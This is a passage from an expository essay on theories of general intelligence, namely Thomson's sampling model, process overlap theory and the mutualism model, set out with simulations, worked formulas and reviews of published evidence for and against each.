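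The loadings are close to what the dice formula predicts. Test 1, for example, used 478 of the 500 shared abilities and had 28 of its own. Its expected correlation with the total of the shared pool is 478 / √(506 × 500), or 0.95, and the factor analysis gave it a loading of 0.955. For test 4, which used 154 shared abilities and 78 of its own, the prediction is 0.45 and the loading was 0.465. The factor in this simulation therefore corresponds to the sum of a person's values across the pool, although that sum was not used to generate the scores.

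The simulated data pass a test of single-factor fit that real intelligence batteries fail, because real batteries also contain group factors. Shalizi considers this mismatch the model's biggest problem and suspects that less uniform sampling would help. Thomson had already suggested in 1939 that education and life organise the mind into "pools" or "clusters", as quoted in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (Deary, Cox and Ritchie, 2016). If verbal tests draw mainly on one cluster and spatial tests on another, group factors appear alongside the general one. Clusters make the model more realistic, but also freer to fit whatever pattern the data show.

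### Narrow tests, unlikely pairs and damaged brains

Few intelligence researchers ever adopted the sampling model. Van der Maas and colleagues attribute this to three findings that Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen cited as evidence against it.

In the bonds model, a test's loading depends on what share of the bonds it uses, so more complex tests should have higher loadings. Many complex tests do load highly, but so do some very narrow ones. Correlations are also sometimes the reverse of what the overlap between tasks would suggest. Searching for an item in a visual display correlates highly with searching for one in a memorised list, although the tasks look unrelated, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. If tests draw on bonds from all over the brain, brain damage should make abilities decline together, but it can destroy one ability and spare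 others.

The evidence from narrow tests is weaker than it appears, because a test with simple instructions may still use many processes. The evidence from the unlikely pairs is weaker too, because how alike two tasks look is a poor guide to what they share in the brain. But anyone who defends the model this way needs a way to count a test's processes without relying on its loading. Otherwise every high loading becomes evidence of many hidden bonds. According to Tredoux, Jensen considered the theory too vague to be directly falsifiable. Its vagueness about how to count processes is the most damaging.

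Brain damage that impairs some abilities and spares others is strong evidence against Thomson's own picture of the brain. As Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth*, Thomson thought of bonds as something like nerve pathways and believed that the brain had little important localisation of function. That view was respectable at the time, but it was wrong. Such damage is less of a problem for a model with clusters of bonds, because an injury could remove one cluster and leave the rest. It is also awkward for a single-cause theory if people imagine the cause as one organ or one supply of energy behind every ability.

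Jensen's position may not have been consistent either. Van der Maas and colleagues note that although he had rejected sampling theory, he argued in similar terms that *g* may not correspond to any one underlying process. In their later work on networks, they describe sampling theory as largely ignored but "not easily dismissed". Nobody seems able to build a test that measures exactly one process, so some overlap between tests looks inevitable. On this view, the positive manifold is a by-product of measurement, and the correlations would disappear if psychologists could build such tests.

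Spearman raised a different objection in 1927, arguing that the bonds model leaves no room for differences between people because the sum of very many independent elements is nearly the same for everyone. In Shalizi's simulation, for example, each ability has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a test that adds up 506 of them has an average of 50,600 and a standard deviation of only about 337. Most people would score within 1 per cent of the average.

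Correlations are unaffected because they use standard scores, and mental tests have no natural zero against which 1 per cent could count as small. A slight difference in capacity might still decide whether someone solves a hard problem. In Tredoux's account, Thomson replied that people might also differ in the typical level or quality of their bonds. This concedes more than he needed to, because if some people have better bonds throughout the pool, the bonds are no longer independent of one another across people, and whatever makes them better is a common cause.

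### General ability in pieces

Tredoux's more fundamental criticism is that the bonds model assumes what it was meant to replace. Because every bond in the pool can help with any test, each bond is already a piece of general ability, and dividing general ability into a thousand pieces does not get rid of it. The laws of chance also produce the correlations only if every test can draw on the same pool and each test has a fixed "richness", the fraction of the pool it uses. Tredoux regards richness as the loading under another name.

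The psychologist Cyril Burt made much the same point in 1940 when he said that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if someone insists that it is made up of countless grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie agree with him that Thomson's mature theory might be another way of stating Spearman's.

The mathematics largely supports this. Test 2, which uses 640 of the 1,000 bonds in the pool, correlates with the total of a person's bonds at 640 / √(640 × 1,000), or 0.8, which is exactly its loading. Among people with the same total, the tests on average no longer correlate. The total therefore plays the same role as the general factor in Spearman's equations. Thomson himself said that on his theory *g* was, as it were, the whole mind. He thought of each test as a part of *g*, whereas Spearman thought of *g* as a component that all the tests shared.

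The criticism applies less well to Thomson's 1916 dice, because he assigned them to particular tests and they did not affect scores on the others. The dice model contains no general ability, but it can be criticized for requiring a special arrangement. The bonds model needs no such arrangement, but it is more open to the original criticism because its bonds come from a pool available to every test.

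Even so, calling the pool general ability doesn't make it a single cause. Thomson rejected the suggestion that he had only shown *g* to be composite, and said in 1949 that the causes behind factors were "an inextricable tangle". If every test uses half the pool, a typical bond affects only half the tests. Only the whole collection is general, and its total is an index in the same sense as a share index. The total also depends on which bonds are in the pool. It can be used to compare two people who have the same kinds of bonds, but it provides no scale for a mind built from different elements, so it doesn't support the cross-kind claim.

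Tredoux also doubts that the model could describe how anyone solves a problem. Hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, so recruiting more bonds does not help unless something coordinates them. This is a fair criticism of the model as an account of thinking, but it matters less to the argument about correlations. Thomson also explicitly denied that the combined effect of several bonds had to be the sum of their separate effects.

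### Whether data can separate the two models

The statistician David Bartholomew, with Deary and Lawn, revived the theory in a modern form in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). They found that existing data could not distinguish it from Spearman's model, either statistically or biologically. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary showed how to fit the bonds model to test scores and use it to estimate a person's mental capacity. They concluded that the bonds model and Spearman's model are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. In 2016, Deary, Cox and Ritchie still saw no way to choose between them.

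A better fit to a table of correlations therefore can't decide the matter, however many people take the tests. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking instead at how the scores themselves are distributed. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, people's scores without random error should lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors. With one factor and three tests, for instance, they would all lie on a line. Thousands of abilities would impose no such restriction. He offers this only as an idea, and it would not work against Spearman's full theory, because the specific factors in that theory also allow error-free scores to fall anywhere.

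Experiments that change a cause of test scores can distinguish the two models better than correlations can. If a single ability produces the scores, improving it should raise every score in proportion to the test's loading, whereas if there are many bonds, improving a few should raise scores only on the tests that use them. The experiment has to act on a small part of the mind, because the expected result is the same under both models if something improves the whole pool of bonds at once, as better childhood nutrition might.

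Thomson meanwhile spent much of his career producing intelligence tests. By 1938, Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew report, he and his staff helped examine about 160,000 of the 500,000 English children who took the selection examination at about age 11 each year. Around that time he said that the real defence of *g* was that it had proved useful. One can select pupils by a total score without taking a view on what causes the correlations. Thomson's own view of the cause kept changing. In his 1947 obituary of Spearman he wrote that there was probably a general factor of intelligence. Tredoux found that Thomson made similar concessions in the 1950 edition of his textbook and removed them a year later.

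## Process overlap theory: shared attention and memory processes in place of one ability

Thomson never settled what his bonds were. In 2016, a century after his dice experiment, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed some candidates from research on attention and memory. Their process overlap theory holds that answering any test item requires several mental processes. Some are specific to the item's content, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Others are executive processes, which control attention and manage the information held in mind, for example by keeping a goal active or replacing outdated information. A vocabulary question and a spatial puzzle have little content in common, but both require executive processes.

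Process overlap theory is a sampling model like Thomson's, since no single process has to take part in every item. The sampling isn't random, however, because executive processes are involved in tests of every kind, whereas verbal processes are involved mainly in verbal tests. This pattern produces group factors as well as a general factor.

### How the overlap produces correlations

In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 specific to fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). A verbal or spatial item used each executive process with a probability of 0.12 and each process from its own content area with a probability of 0.28, or about 6 executive and 14 specific processes per item. For fluid reasoning items, they reversed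 the two probabilities.

These figures determine how many processes two items share on average. Two verbal items, for instance, share 0.72 executive processes (50 × 0.12 × 0.12) and 3.92 verbal processes (50 × 0.28 × 0.28).

| Pair of items | Shared executive processes | Shared specific processes |
|---|---|---|
| Two verbal | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| One verbal, one spatial | 0.72 | 0 |
| One verbal, one fluid reasoning | 1.68 | 0 |
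| Two fluid reasoning | 3.92 | 0.72 |

Every pair of tests shares some processes on average, so all the tests correlate positively, and tests with the same kind of content correlate more strongly. Fluid reasoning items share more processes with verbal items than spatial items do, which is why fluid reasoning has the highest loading on *g* in the simulation.

### The formula

Thomson's dice were simply added up. Kovacs and Conway instead use a formula from item response theory, which models the chance that a particular person will answer a particular item correctly. They group the processes an item needs into domains, such as executive and verbal, and calculate a chance of success for each domain:

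S = the sum, over the processes used in the domain, of a × (Θ − b)

chance of meeting the domain's demands = e^S / (1 + e^S)

Here Θ is the person's level on one process, b is the item's difficulty in that domain, and a (the item's discrimination) sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The chance of solving the item is the product of the chances for all its domains.

Suppose a verbal item needs two executive and two verbal processes, with every a equal to 1 and every b equal to 0. Three people might have these levels, where 0 is average:

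| | Executive levels | Verbal levels | Chance of meeting executive demands | Chance of meeting verbal demands | Chance of solving the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Person B | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Person C | −1 and −1 | 3 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Person B has one weak verbal process and makes up for it with the other. Person C has outstanding verbal skills but can't use them to make up for poor control of attention. Each person's four levels add up to 4, so if all the processes went into a single sum, all three would have a 98 per cent chance.

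A verbal weakness would limit success on this item as severely as an executive one, but it would affect only verbal items. An executive weakness lowers scores on every kind of test, an effect Kovacs and Conway call a bottleneck.

Published accounts differ on whether executive processes can compensate for one another. They can in Conway and colleagues' formula, but *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) describes the theory as requiring a sufficient level of each process. A person with executive levels of 3 and −1 would have a 0.88 chance of meeting the executive demands if the levels are added together, but only a 0.26 chance if each process must be sufficient on its own.

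### Fluid reasoning and working memory

The theory is meant to explain why fluid reasoning is so hard to tell apart from *g*. Deary and colleagues measured the two with different tests in people in their early seventies and found a correlation of 0.98. Kovacs and Conway argue that the two are so closely related because fluid reasoning tests depend heavily on executive processes.

Process overlap theory draws much of its account from research on working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person works on something. A short-term memory test might have people remember a list of locations. A working memory test adds a second task, such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical after each location. *Attention control and process overlap theory* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1999 study in which working memory predicted fluid reasoning even after the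 researchers controlled for short-term memory, while short-term memory did not predict it once they controlled for working memory. This suggests that the link depends more on controlling attention than on storage.

Experimental evidence also supports this account. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did worse at completing patterns of shapes when another task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied their verbal or visual storage. However, the same article notes that tests that require people to combine several relations in mind predict fluid reasoning much better than tests of executive control do.

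The strength of the link between working memory and fluid reasoning also depends on the time limit. Kaufman (2016), in *Commentary on Kovacs and Conway, Process Overlap Theory*, cites an experiment in which working memory explained all the variation in fluid reasoning when people had 20 minutes for the reasoning test, but only 38 per cent when they had 60 minutes. He also cites a study of academically advanced students in which those with signs of attention deficit scored lower on working memory but no lower on fluid reasoning, and asks how the theory would account for these students. One possible answer is that executive processes compensate for one another, but only one version of the theory allows this.

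Kovacs and Conway argued that fluid reasoning and *g* are different because working memory correlates at 0.85 with fluid reasoning and 0.48 with *g*. Deary and colleagues replied that both figures came from the same data, analysed in different ways. They also found that fluid reasoning and *g* relate to the size of different brain regions in almost identical ways.

### Low scorers and worst trials

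Spearman observed in 1927 that *g* accounts for more of the differences among people of low ability than among people of high ability. The formula offers an explanation. If better verbal skills raise someone's chance of meeting an item's verbal demands from 0.12 to 0.88, the chance of solving the item rises by only 9 percentage points when the chance of meeting the executive demands is 0.12, but by 67 points when it is 0.88. Weak executive processes therefore tend to limit a person's scores on different tests together, and specific skills make little difference. Among people with strong executive processes, scores depend more on specific skills.

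The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis that supports it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with about 800 to 4,000 children in each analysis. They split the children into a higher and a lower half by their scores on one test and ran a principal component analysis on three other tests. The first component accounted for more variance in the lower half at every age, but the difference was significant only at age 7, and mainly among girls.

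Deary and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 681 older people, using shrinkage of the frontal lobes, which support many executive processes. A common factor accounted for 52.7 per cent of the variance in test scores among people with the most shrinkage and 29.1 per cent among those with the least. The difference was large, but the estimates were too imprecise for it to be statistically significant.

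The theory is also meant to explain the worst-performance rule, under which people's worst performances on cognitive tasks predict *g* better than their best ones. A person's fastest responses in a reaction-time task show what they can do when attentive, while a very slow response often means that their attention lapsed. Such lapses can lower scores on any test. Kaufman considers this a reasonable solution to a puzzle that nobody had satisfactorily explained. Deary and colleagues doubt that either the rule or the pattern among low scorers, if it exists at all, is large enough to matter much to a theory of intelligence.

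They also argue that a bottleneck need not involve executive processes. In a theory psychologist Mike Anderson proposed in 1992, all thinking depends on one basic mechanism, while separate processors handle different kinds of problem. Deary and colleagues compare the mechanism to a cassette player and the processors to tapes, since even a good tape sounds bad on a damaged player. A brain that works less efficiently overall could therefore limit performance on every test, much as weak executive processes could.

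### Simulations and direct tests

Conway and colleagues simulated their imaginary people's scores on nine tests of 100 items each. Over 200 runs, a standard model fitted the scores almost perfectly. The model had a *g* factor above verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning factors, but the simulation, like Thomson's dice, contained no single general ability.

The simulation is closer to a general ability than this suggests. No executive process is needed for every item, but the chance that none of the 100 items in a verbal or spatial test uses a particular process is 0.88 to the power of 100, or about 3 in a million. In practice, all nine tests draw on all 50 executive processes, so the sum of those processes is common to every test. Tredoux's criticism of the bonds model, that a pool available to every test is already a general ability divided into parts, applies here too.

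The simulation also included separate measures of inhibition (suppressing a habitual response), updating and shifting between tasks. Each explained about 16 per cent of the variance in *g*. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three real datasets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, only updating made a significant contribution of its own. They attribute the difference to tasks that don't isolate single processes. That may be right, but an important prediction, that all three processes contribute to *g*, remains unconfirmed.

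Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, tested the same prediction with 228 adults. If *g* comes from several independent processes, different kinds of attention should explain different parts of it. They measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions, and found that these explained *g* only through what they shared with one another. The result counts against the theory for these processes, though other processes might contribute separately.

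Frischkorn and von Bastian obtained still weaker relations in 237 young adults. They isolated executive processes by comparing response times in conditions that demanded more or less of them. The resulting factors correlated with fluid reasoning at between 0.02 and −0.22, while general processing speed correlated at between −0.17 and −0.36. (The correlations are mostly negative because longer response times go with lower reasoning scores.)

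Burgoyne and colleagues reached a very different result with 399 adults, who took four tests of attention control and three each of working memory, fluid reasoning and sound discrimination. Attention control had a loading of 0.98 on *g*, while the other abilities had loadings of 0.72 to 0.81. When the researchers replaced *g* with attention control, the correlation between fluid reasoning and sound discrimination fell from 0.58 to −0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning fell from 0.70 to 0.37. The correlation between working memory and sound discrimination went from 0.38 to −0.48, which they could not explain. They also acknowledged that including tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary, might have weakened the link between attention control and *g*.

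Much of the disagreement arises from how researchers measure attention. A common method subtracts a person's response time in an easy condition from their time in a hard one. If each time has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.8, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. Burgoyne and colleagues avoided such differences, for instance by shortening the time limit until people began to make mistakes. But these scores also reflect everything else the task requires. Frischkorn and von Bastian kept the comparison between conditions and used a statistical model to remove random error, so unreliable scores alone don't easily explain their weak correlations.

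### General ability under another name

Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* and IQ are indices with no causal role, much like socioeconomic status. They recommend reporting a profile of specific abilities alongside an IQ score, especially for high scorers, whose abilities may differ more from one another. Executive processes matter so much to such an index because they so often limit human performance. A mind with different limitations would need a different index, so the theory does not support the cross-kind claim.

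Burgoyne and colleagues question whether the theory can treat *g* as merely an index. Kovacs and Conway regard fluid reasoning as a real ability that causes test scores, yet in their own diagram fluid reasoning and *g* both draw only on executive processes and are almost perfectly correlated. It's hard to see why the theory should count only fluid reasoning as real. If executive processes cause the correlations between tests, Burgoyne and colleagues see no reason not to draw *g* as a cause too.

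The main objection is that a set of executive processes used in nearly every test is itself close to a general ability. Deary and colleagues call executive processes and working memory "almost exact redescriptions of *g*". Schubert and Rey-Mermet (2019) ask whether the theory merely replaces the problems of general intelligence with those of attentional control.

Conway and colleagues reply that there are many executive processes and that no single one has to be involved in every test. Researchers have distinguished several, including maintaining a goal, selecting what to attend to and removing outdated information. Conway and colleagues concede that if these processes were interchangeable, it would be fair to call the whole set a general ability.

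The reply therefore depends on showing that executive processes vary independently across people and that each contributes separately to *g*. The theory needs more than one such process, but in the direct tests only updating made a clear separate contribution.

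## The mutualism model: abilities that help each other grow

In sampling models such as Thomson's, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated as people grow up. A child with a good short-term memory can learn better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make more efficient use of memory. Language and reasoning may support each other in a similar way. If most abilities help one another develop, they will end up positively correlated, even if they were unrelated at first and no single factor influences them all. The model is named after mutualism in biology, a relationship between two species that benefits both.

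### Lakes and the growth equation

Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Suppose a biologist measures the water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals in many small lakes, and lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. A factor analysis would produce a general factor for lakes, but this factor need not reflect a single underlying property, because the parts of a lake affect one another. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since real lakes also contain a lot of competition and would not show a simple positive manifold.

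They adapted their equation from the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations that eat, compete with or help one another. For each ability *i*:

growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × (the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all other abilities *j*)

- xᵢ is the person's present level of the ability.
- aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows.
- Kᵢ is the ability's own resource, the level it would reach without help. Van der Maas and colleagues think of it mainly as a biological limit, such as the size of the brain system involved.
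- Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from ability *j* to ability *i*. It is the same for everyone, whereas the other quantities differ between people.

The first half of the equation describes how an ability grows without help from the others. Its growth speeds up at first, slows as the ability approaches the limit set by its resource, and stops at that limit. The second half adds the help it receives from every other ability, in proportion to their levels.

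Growth stops for good when the two halves add up to zero. Dividing everything by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ then leaves Kᵢ − xᵢ plus the weighted help equal to zero, or:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all other abilities *j*

Each ability therefore settles at its own resource plus the weighted help from the others. This sum does not include growth rates or starting levels, so they affect how a person's abilities develop but not their final levels.

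Two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.2 settle at x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁. Solving these equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.2K₂)/0.96 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.2K₁)/0.96, so each resource, K₁ and K₂, contributes to both abilities. If the two resources are independent and vary equally across people, the variance of each ability is proportional to 1 + 0.2², or 1.04. The covariance (how much the abilities vary together) is proportional to 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. The correlation is therefore 0.4/1.04, about 0.38, although the abilities have nothing in common at the start.

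### Three simulations

Van der Maas and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The growth rates had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the resources an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the starting levels an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. They let every ability reach its final level and analysed these levels as if they were test scores.

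| Simulation | Resources | Links | Correlations between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Independent | 0 | About 0 | None |
| General factor | Correlated at 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | One |
| Mutualism | Independent | 0.05 | About 0.5 | One |

The second simulation represents the usual explanation, in which people who have more of one resource tend to have more of the others. The third has no such tendency, yet its correlations are almost the same. Its first principal component would account for about 54 per cent of the variance, well within the typical range for human batteries. With equal links, the mutualism model is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no one could distinguish them using scores collected at a single time. Other patterns of links, such as a circle in which each ability helps the next, do not match any factor model.

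Some of the links can be negative, as they might be if two skills compete for practice time. Van der Maas and colleagues also drew the links at random around an average of 0.05, and the positive manifold still appeared even though about a fifth of them were negative.

The model is much more sensitive to the average strength of the links. The formula for the final levels gives these results for 16 abilities with equal links and an average resource of 3:

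| Strength of every link | Correlation between abilities | Average final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.26 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 12 |
| 0.06 | 0.87 | 30 |
| 0.065 | 0.99 | 120 |

At about 0.067 the abilities grow without limit. A correlation near 0.5, the usual figure for human tests, therefore requires link strengths within a fairly narrow range. A more realistic account of growth might be less sensitive to link strength, so this doesn't refute the model. The third simulation shows that mutual help can produce human-like correlations, but not why it would produce them so regularly in different countries and test batteries.

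### Clusters of abilities

Real test batteries have group factors as well as a general one. To produce group factors, van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four clusters, with links of 0.08 within a cluster and 0.02 between clusters. The simulated scores now required four factors, one for each cluster. These factors correlated with one another, and a single general factor accounted for the correlations. This is the hierarchy Carroll found in human data. If the links between clusters became weaker still, the four factors would become nearly independent and the general factor would fade away.

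The correlations in this example, about 0.25 within a cluster and 0.13 between clusters, are lower than those in real test batteries, but stronger links would raise them. The pattern of links is also as much an assumption as the group factors it replaces, unless researchers can find out independently which abilities help which. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest doing this by experiment. For instance, if changing short-term memory alters arithmetic performance, the model should include that link.

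### What differs between people

If there is no *g* in the third simulation, differences in resources must make some people better than others at nearly everything, because the links are the same for everyone. With links of 0.05, each ability settles at the total of its own resource and a fifth of the sum of all 16 resources, with that total divided by 1.05. Some people happen to have a slightly higher sum than others, and mutual help spreads that advantage to every ability.

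Two people can have the same sum for different reasons. The earlier example with two abilities and links of 0.2 shows this:

| | Resources for vocabulary and reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 and 2 | 4.58 | 2.92 | 7.50 |
| Person B | 3 and 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| Person C | 2 and 4 | 2.92 | 4.58 | 7.50 |

All three people have the same total, but any two of them differ in both resources and both abilities. With 16 abilities, one person may have a high total because of an excellent memory, another because of strong language skills, and a third because they have no serious weakness. The total can still serve as an index for prediction. But it depends on how human abilities happen to help one another, so a mind with other abilities, or other links between them, would need a different index.

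Tredoux criticized Thomson's pool of bonds as general ability divided into pieces. That criticism partly applies to the mutualism model too, because the sum of the resources enters into every ability. But the resource for vocabulary affects reasoning only by first improving vocabulary, whereas Thomson's bonds could contribute directly to any test. If the link between vocabulary and reasoning were cut early in childhood, reasoning would get no benefit from the vocabulary resource.

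This difference helps the model answer two of the objections to sampling theory. Tests that seem to have nothing in common may correlate because one ability helped the other develop years earlier. Short-term memory, for example, matters much more while someone is learning a skill than after the skill has become automatic. Brain damage in an adult could therefore destroy one ability but spare another, even if the two correlate highly across people. Unlike sampling theory, the model also implies that the positive manifold would survive better measurement.

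Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute the mutualism model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Burgoyne and colleagues found that attention control came close to doing so, but Frischkorn and von Bastian did not.

### High loadings and cultural content

In the mutualism model, an ability can have a high loading on *g* because it helps many others grow or because many others help it. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated both cases by giving one ability the strongest influence on the rest and then reversing all the links. That ability had the highest loading each time. Psychologists often treat a test with a high loading as a guide to what *g* is, but in this model the loading alone doesn't show whether the ability gives or receives the influence.

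Vocabulary may get a lot of help from other abilities. *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan, Wicherts and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales, the most familiar IQ tests. It measured how much each subtest depends on culture by the share of its questions that test publishers had changed when adapting the scales for 13 countries. Publishers had changed 35 per cent of the vocabulary questions and 22 per cent of the general knowledge questions, but only 1 per cent of the tasks that involve copying patterns with blocks and none of the digit-repetition tasks.

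The more a subtest depended on culture, the more of its variance it shared with *g*, with a correlation of 0.82 in the children's scale and 0.83 in the adults'. This is surprising if *g* is a basic capacity for processing information, because a vocabulary question requires little reasoning on the spot. Kan and colleagues suggest that people with strong reasoning and memory acquire more knowledge and then enter demanding schools and jobs, which develop their knowledge further. The *g* loadings would then reflect what a society teaches and rewards.

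Kan and colleagues also looked at heritability, the share of the differences between people that twin studies attribute to genes. Across 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants, subtests that depended more on culture tended to be more heritable among adults, with a correlation of 0.40. Among children, the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. They explain the adult result in the same way. If genes help people get into stimulating environments, a twin study that assumes genes and environments are unrelated will count the benefits of those environments as genetic.

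Defenders of a single ability can reply that building up a vocabulary over many years may demand more *g* than any reasoning test does. Kan and colleagues object that nobody has shown how demanding that learning is. They also accept that a causal *g* could be added to their account, though it isn't needed, and that their data cannot show which explanation is correct. The original mutualism model also needed an extra assumption to explain why more heritable abilities have higher loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues had to assume weak genetic correlations between the resources, which brings the model slightly closer to a common-cause explanation.

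The mix of subtests may explain part of the result. The five subtests that depend most on culture all belong to the Wechsler verbal scale, and a first component gives more weight to whatever kind of test is most common in a battery. Kan and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing 42 tests from several batteries, taken by 126 pairs of adult twins, most of whom grew up apart. The tests that depended more on culture again tended to have higher loadings, under several ways of classifying them. These findings concern individual tests, so they are compatible with the near-perfect correlation that Deary and colleagues found between *g* and a broader fluid reasoning factor.

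### Whether *g* grows stronger with age

If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other grow, the general factor should be weak in early childhood and then strengthen. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. He measured the strength of *g* as the share of variance in total scores that the general factor accounts for. This share rose only slightly between the ages of 2½ and about 10. Much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took, since the average loadings did not show the same trend. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm the mutualism model, but noted important limitations.

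One reply is that most of the rise may happen before the age of 2½. Van der Maas and colleagues cite research in which tests given to infants at 7 and 12 months correlated much less with one another than tests of older children do. In their simulation, stronger links also made the rise very brief. With links of 0.065, *g* reached full strength before the average level of the abilities began to climb.

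But links of 0.065 also produce final correlations of about 0.99, far higher than in any real test battery. With links of 0.05, the final correlations are realistic, but they keep rising through most of development, a pattern Gignac did not find. A version with unequal links might avoid this problem. His result is evidence against the simple model, but not against the idea that abilities help one another to some extent.

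The model explains why test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict intelligence at 18, while scores in later childhood predict it well. Early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, which in the model don't affect the level a person finally reaches. But the simulation with a general factor and no links produced the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

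Gignac made a second case against mutualism in 2016, based on the correlations that remain between group factors. *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016) reported simulations in which his main premise was wrong.

### Following vocabulary and reasoning over time

A more direct test is to see whether people who are good at one thing later improve more at another. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on completing patterns of shapes. They retested more than 560 of them about a year and a half later, and compared three explanations of the changes:

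- Growth in a single general factor raises both scores.
- Reasoning helps people to acquire vocabulary, but vocabulary does not help reasoning. This is Cattell's investment theory.
- Each ability helps the other, as the mutualism model predicts.

The third explanation fitted the data almost perfectly, and the other two fitted much less well. Among people who started with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, with a standardised effect of 0.20. The corresponding effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was 0.14. Both effects are small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains and 2 per cent of those in vocabulary gains. Kievit and colleagues thought a general factor was still possible, and that general ability and mutual help most likely work together, with development amplifying differences that exist from an early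 age.

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the effects may be an illusion caused by regression to the mean. Suppose two teenagers get the same score on the reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities correlate, that teenager probably reasons better than the score suggests and was tested on a bad day. That teenager's score will probably rise more at the retest, even if neither person's reasoning has changed.

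When Sorjonen and colleagues stopped adjusting for people's starting scores in reasoning, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02. People with large vocabularies did not improve more in reasoning than everyone else. The researchers also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should turn a real positive effect into a negative one. The effects stayed positive, though they were no longer statistically significant.

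This seriously weakens the 2017 evidence, but the comparison without any adjustment may be too harsh a test. In the growth equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its limit. People with large vocabularies also tended to start with better reasoning, so they may have had less room to improve, which could hide a real benefit of vocabulary. Adjusting for the starting score is reasonable in principle, but a single test score includes the effects of a good or bad day, and Sorjonen and colleagues found in simulations that using several measures from the same day doesn't solve the problem.

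The evidence from younger children is stronger. Kievit and colleagues had predicted, before seeing those data, that the effects would be larger earlier in life. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) analysed the scores of 227 children tested at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. Vocabulary's effect on gains in reasoning was 0.33 in the first year and 0.45 in the second, and reasoning's effect on gains in vocabulary was 0.22 and 0.28. All four effects were larger than in the older group, although the differences for reasoning's effect on vocabulary were not statistically significant.

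They also fitted a growth curve to each ability. Children who started with larger vocabularies improved faster in reasoning over the whole period (an effect of 0.43), and those who started with better reasoning improved faster in vocabulary (0.51). This analysis did not adjust for the starting level of the ability that was improving, and Sorjonen and colleagues accept that their criticism applies less to it.

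To check whether their method was biased towards the more complicated model, Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of scores in which a growing general factor produced all the changes. The method selected the general factor model for 999 of them. This makes a single growing factor an unlikely explanation of the children's scores, but explanations that involve neither a single factor nor mutual help are still possible. For example, good teaching or a supportive home could give a child a large vocabulary at 6 and also make reasoning improve faster afterwards.

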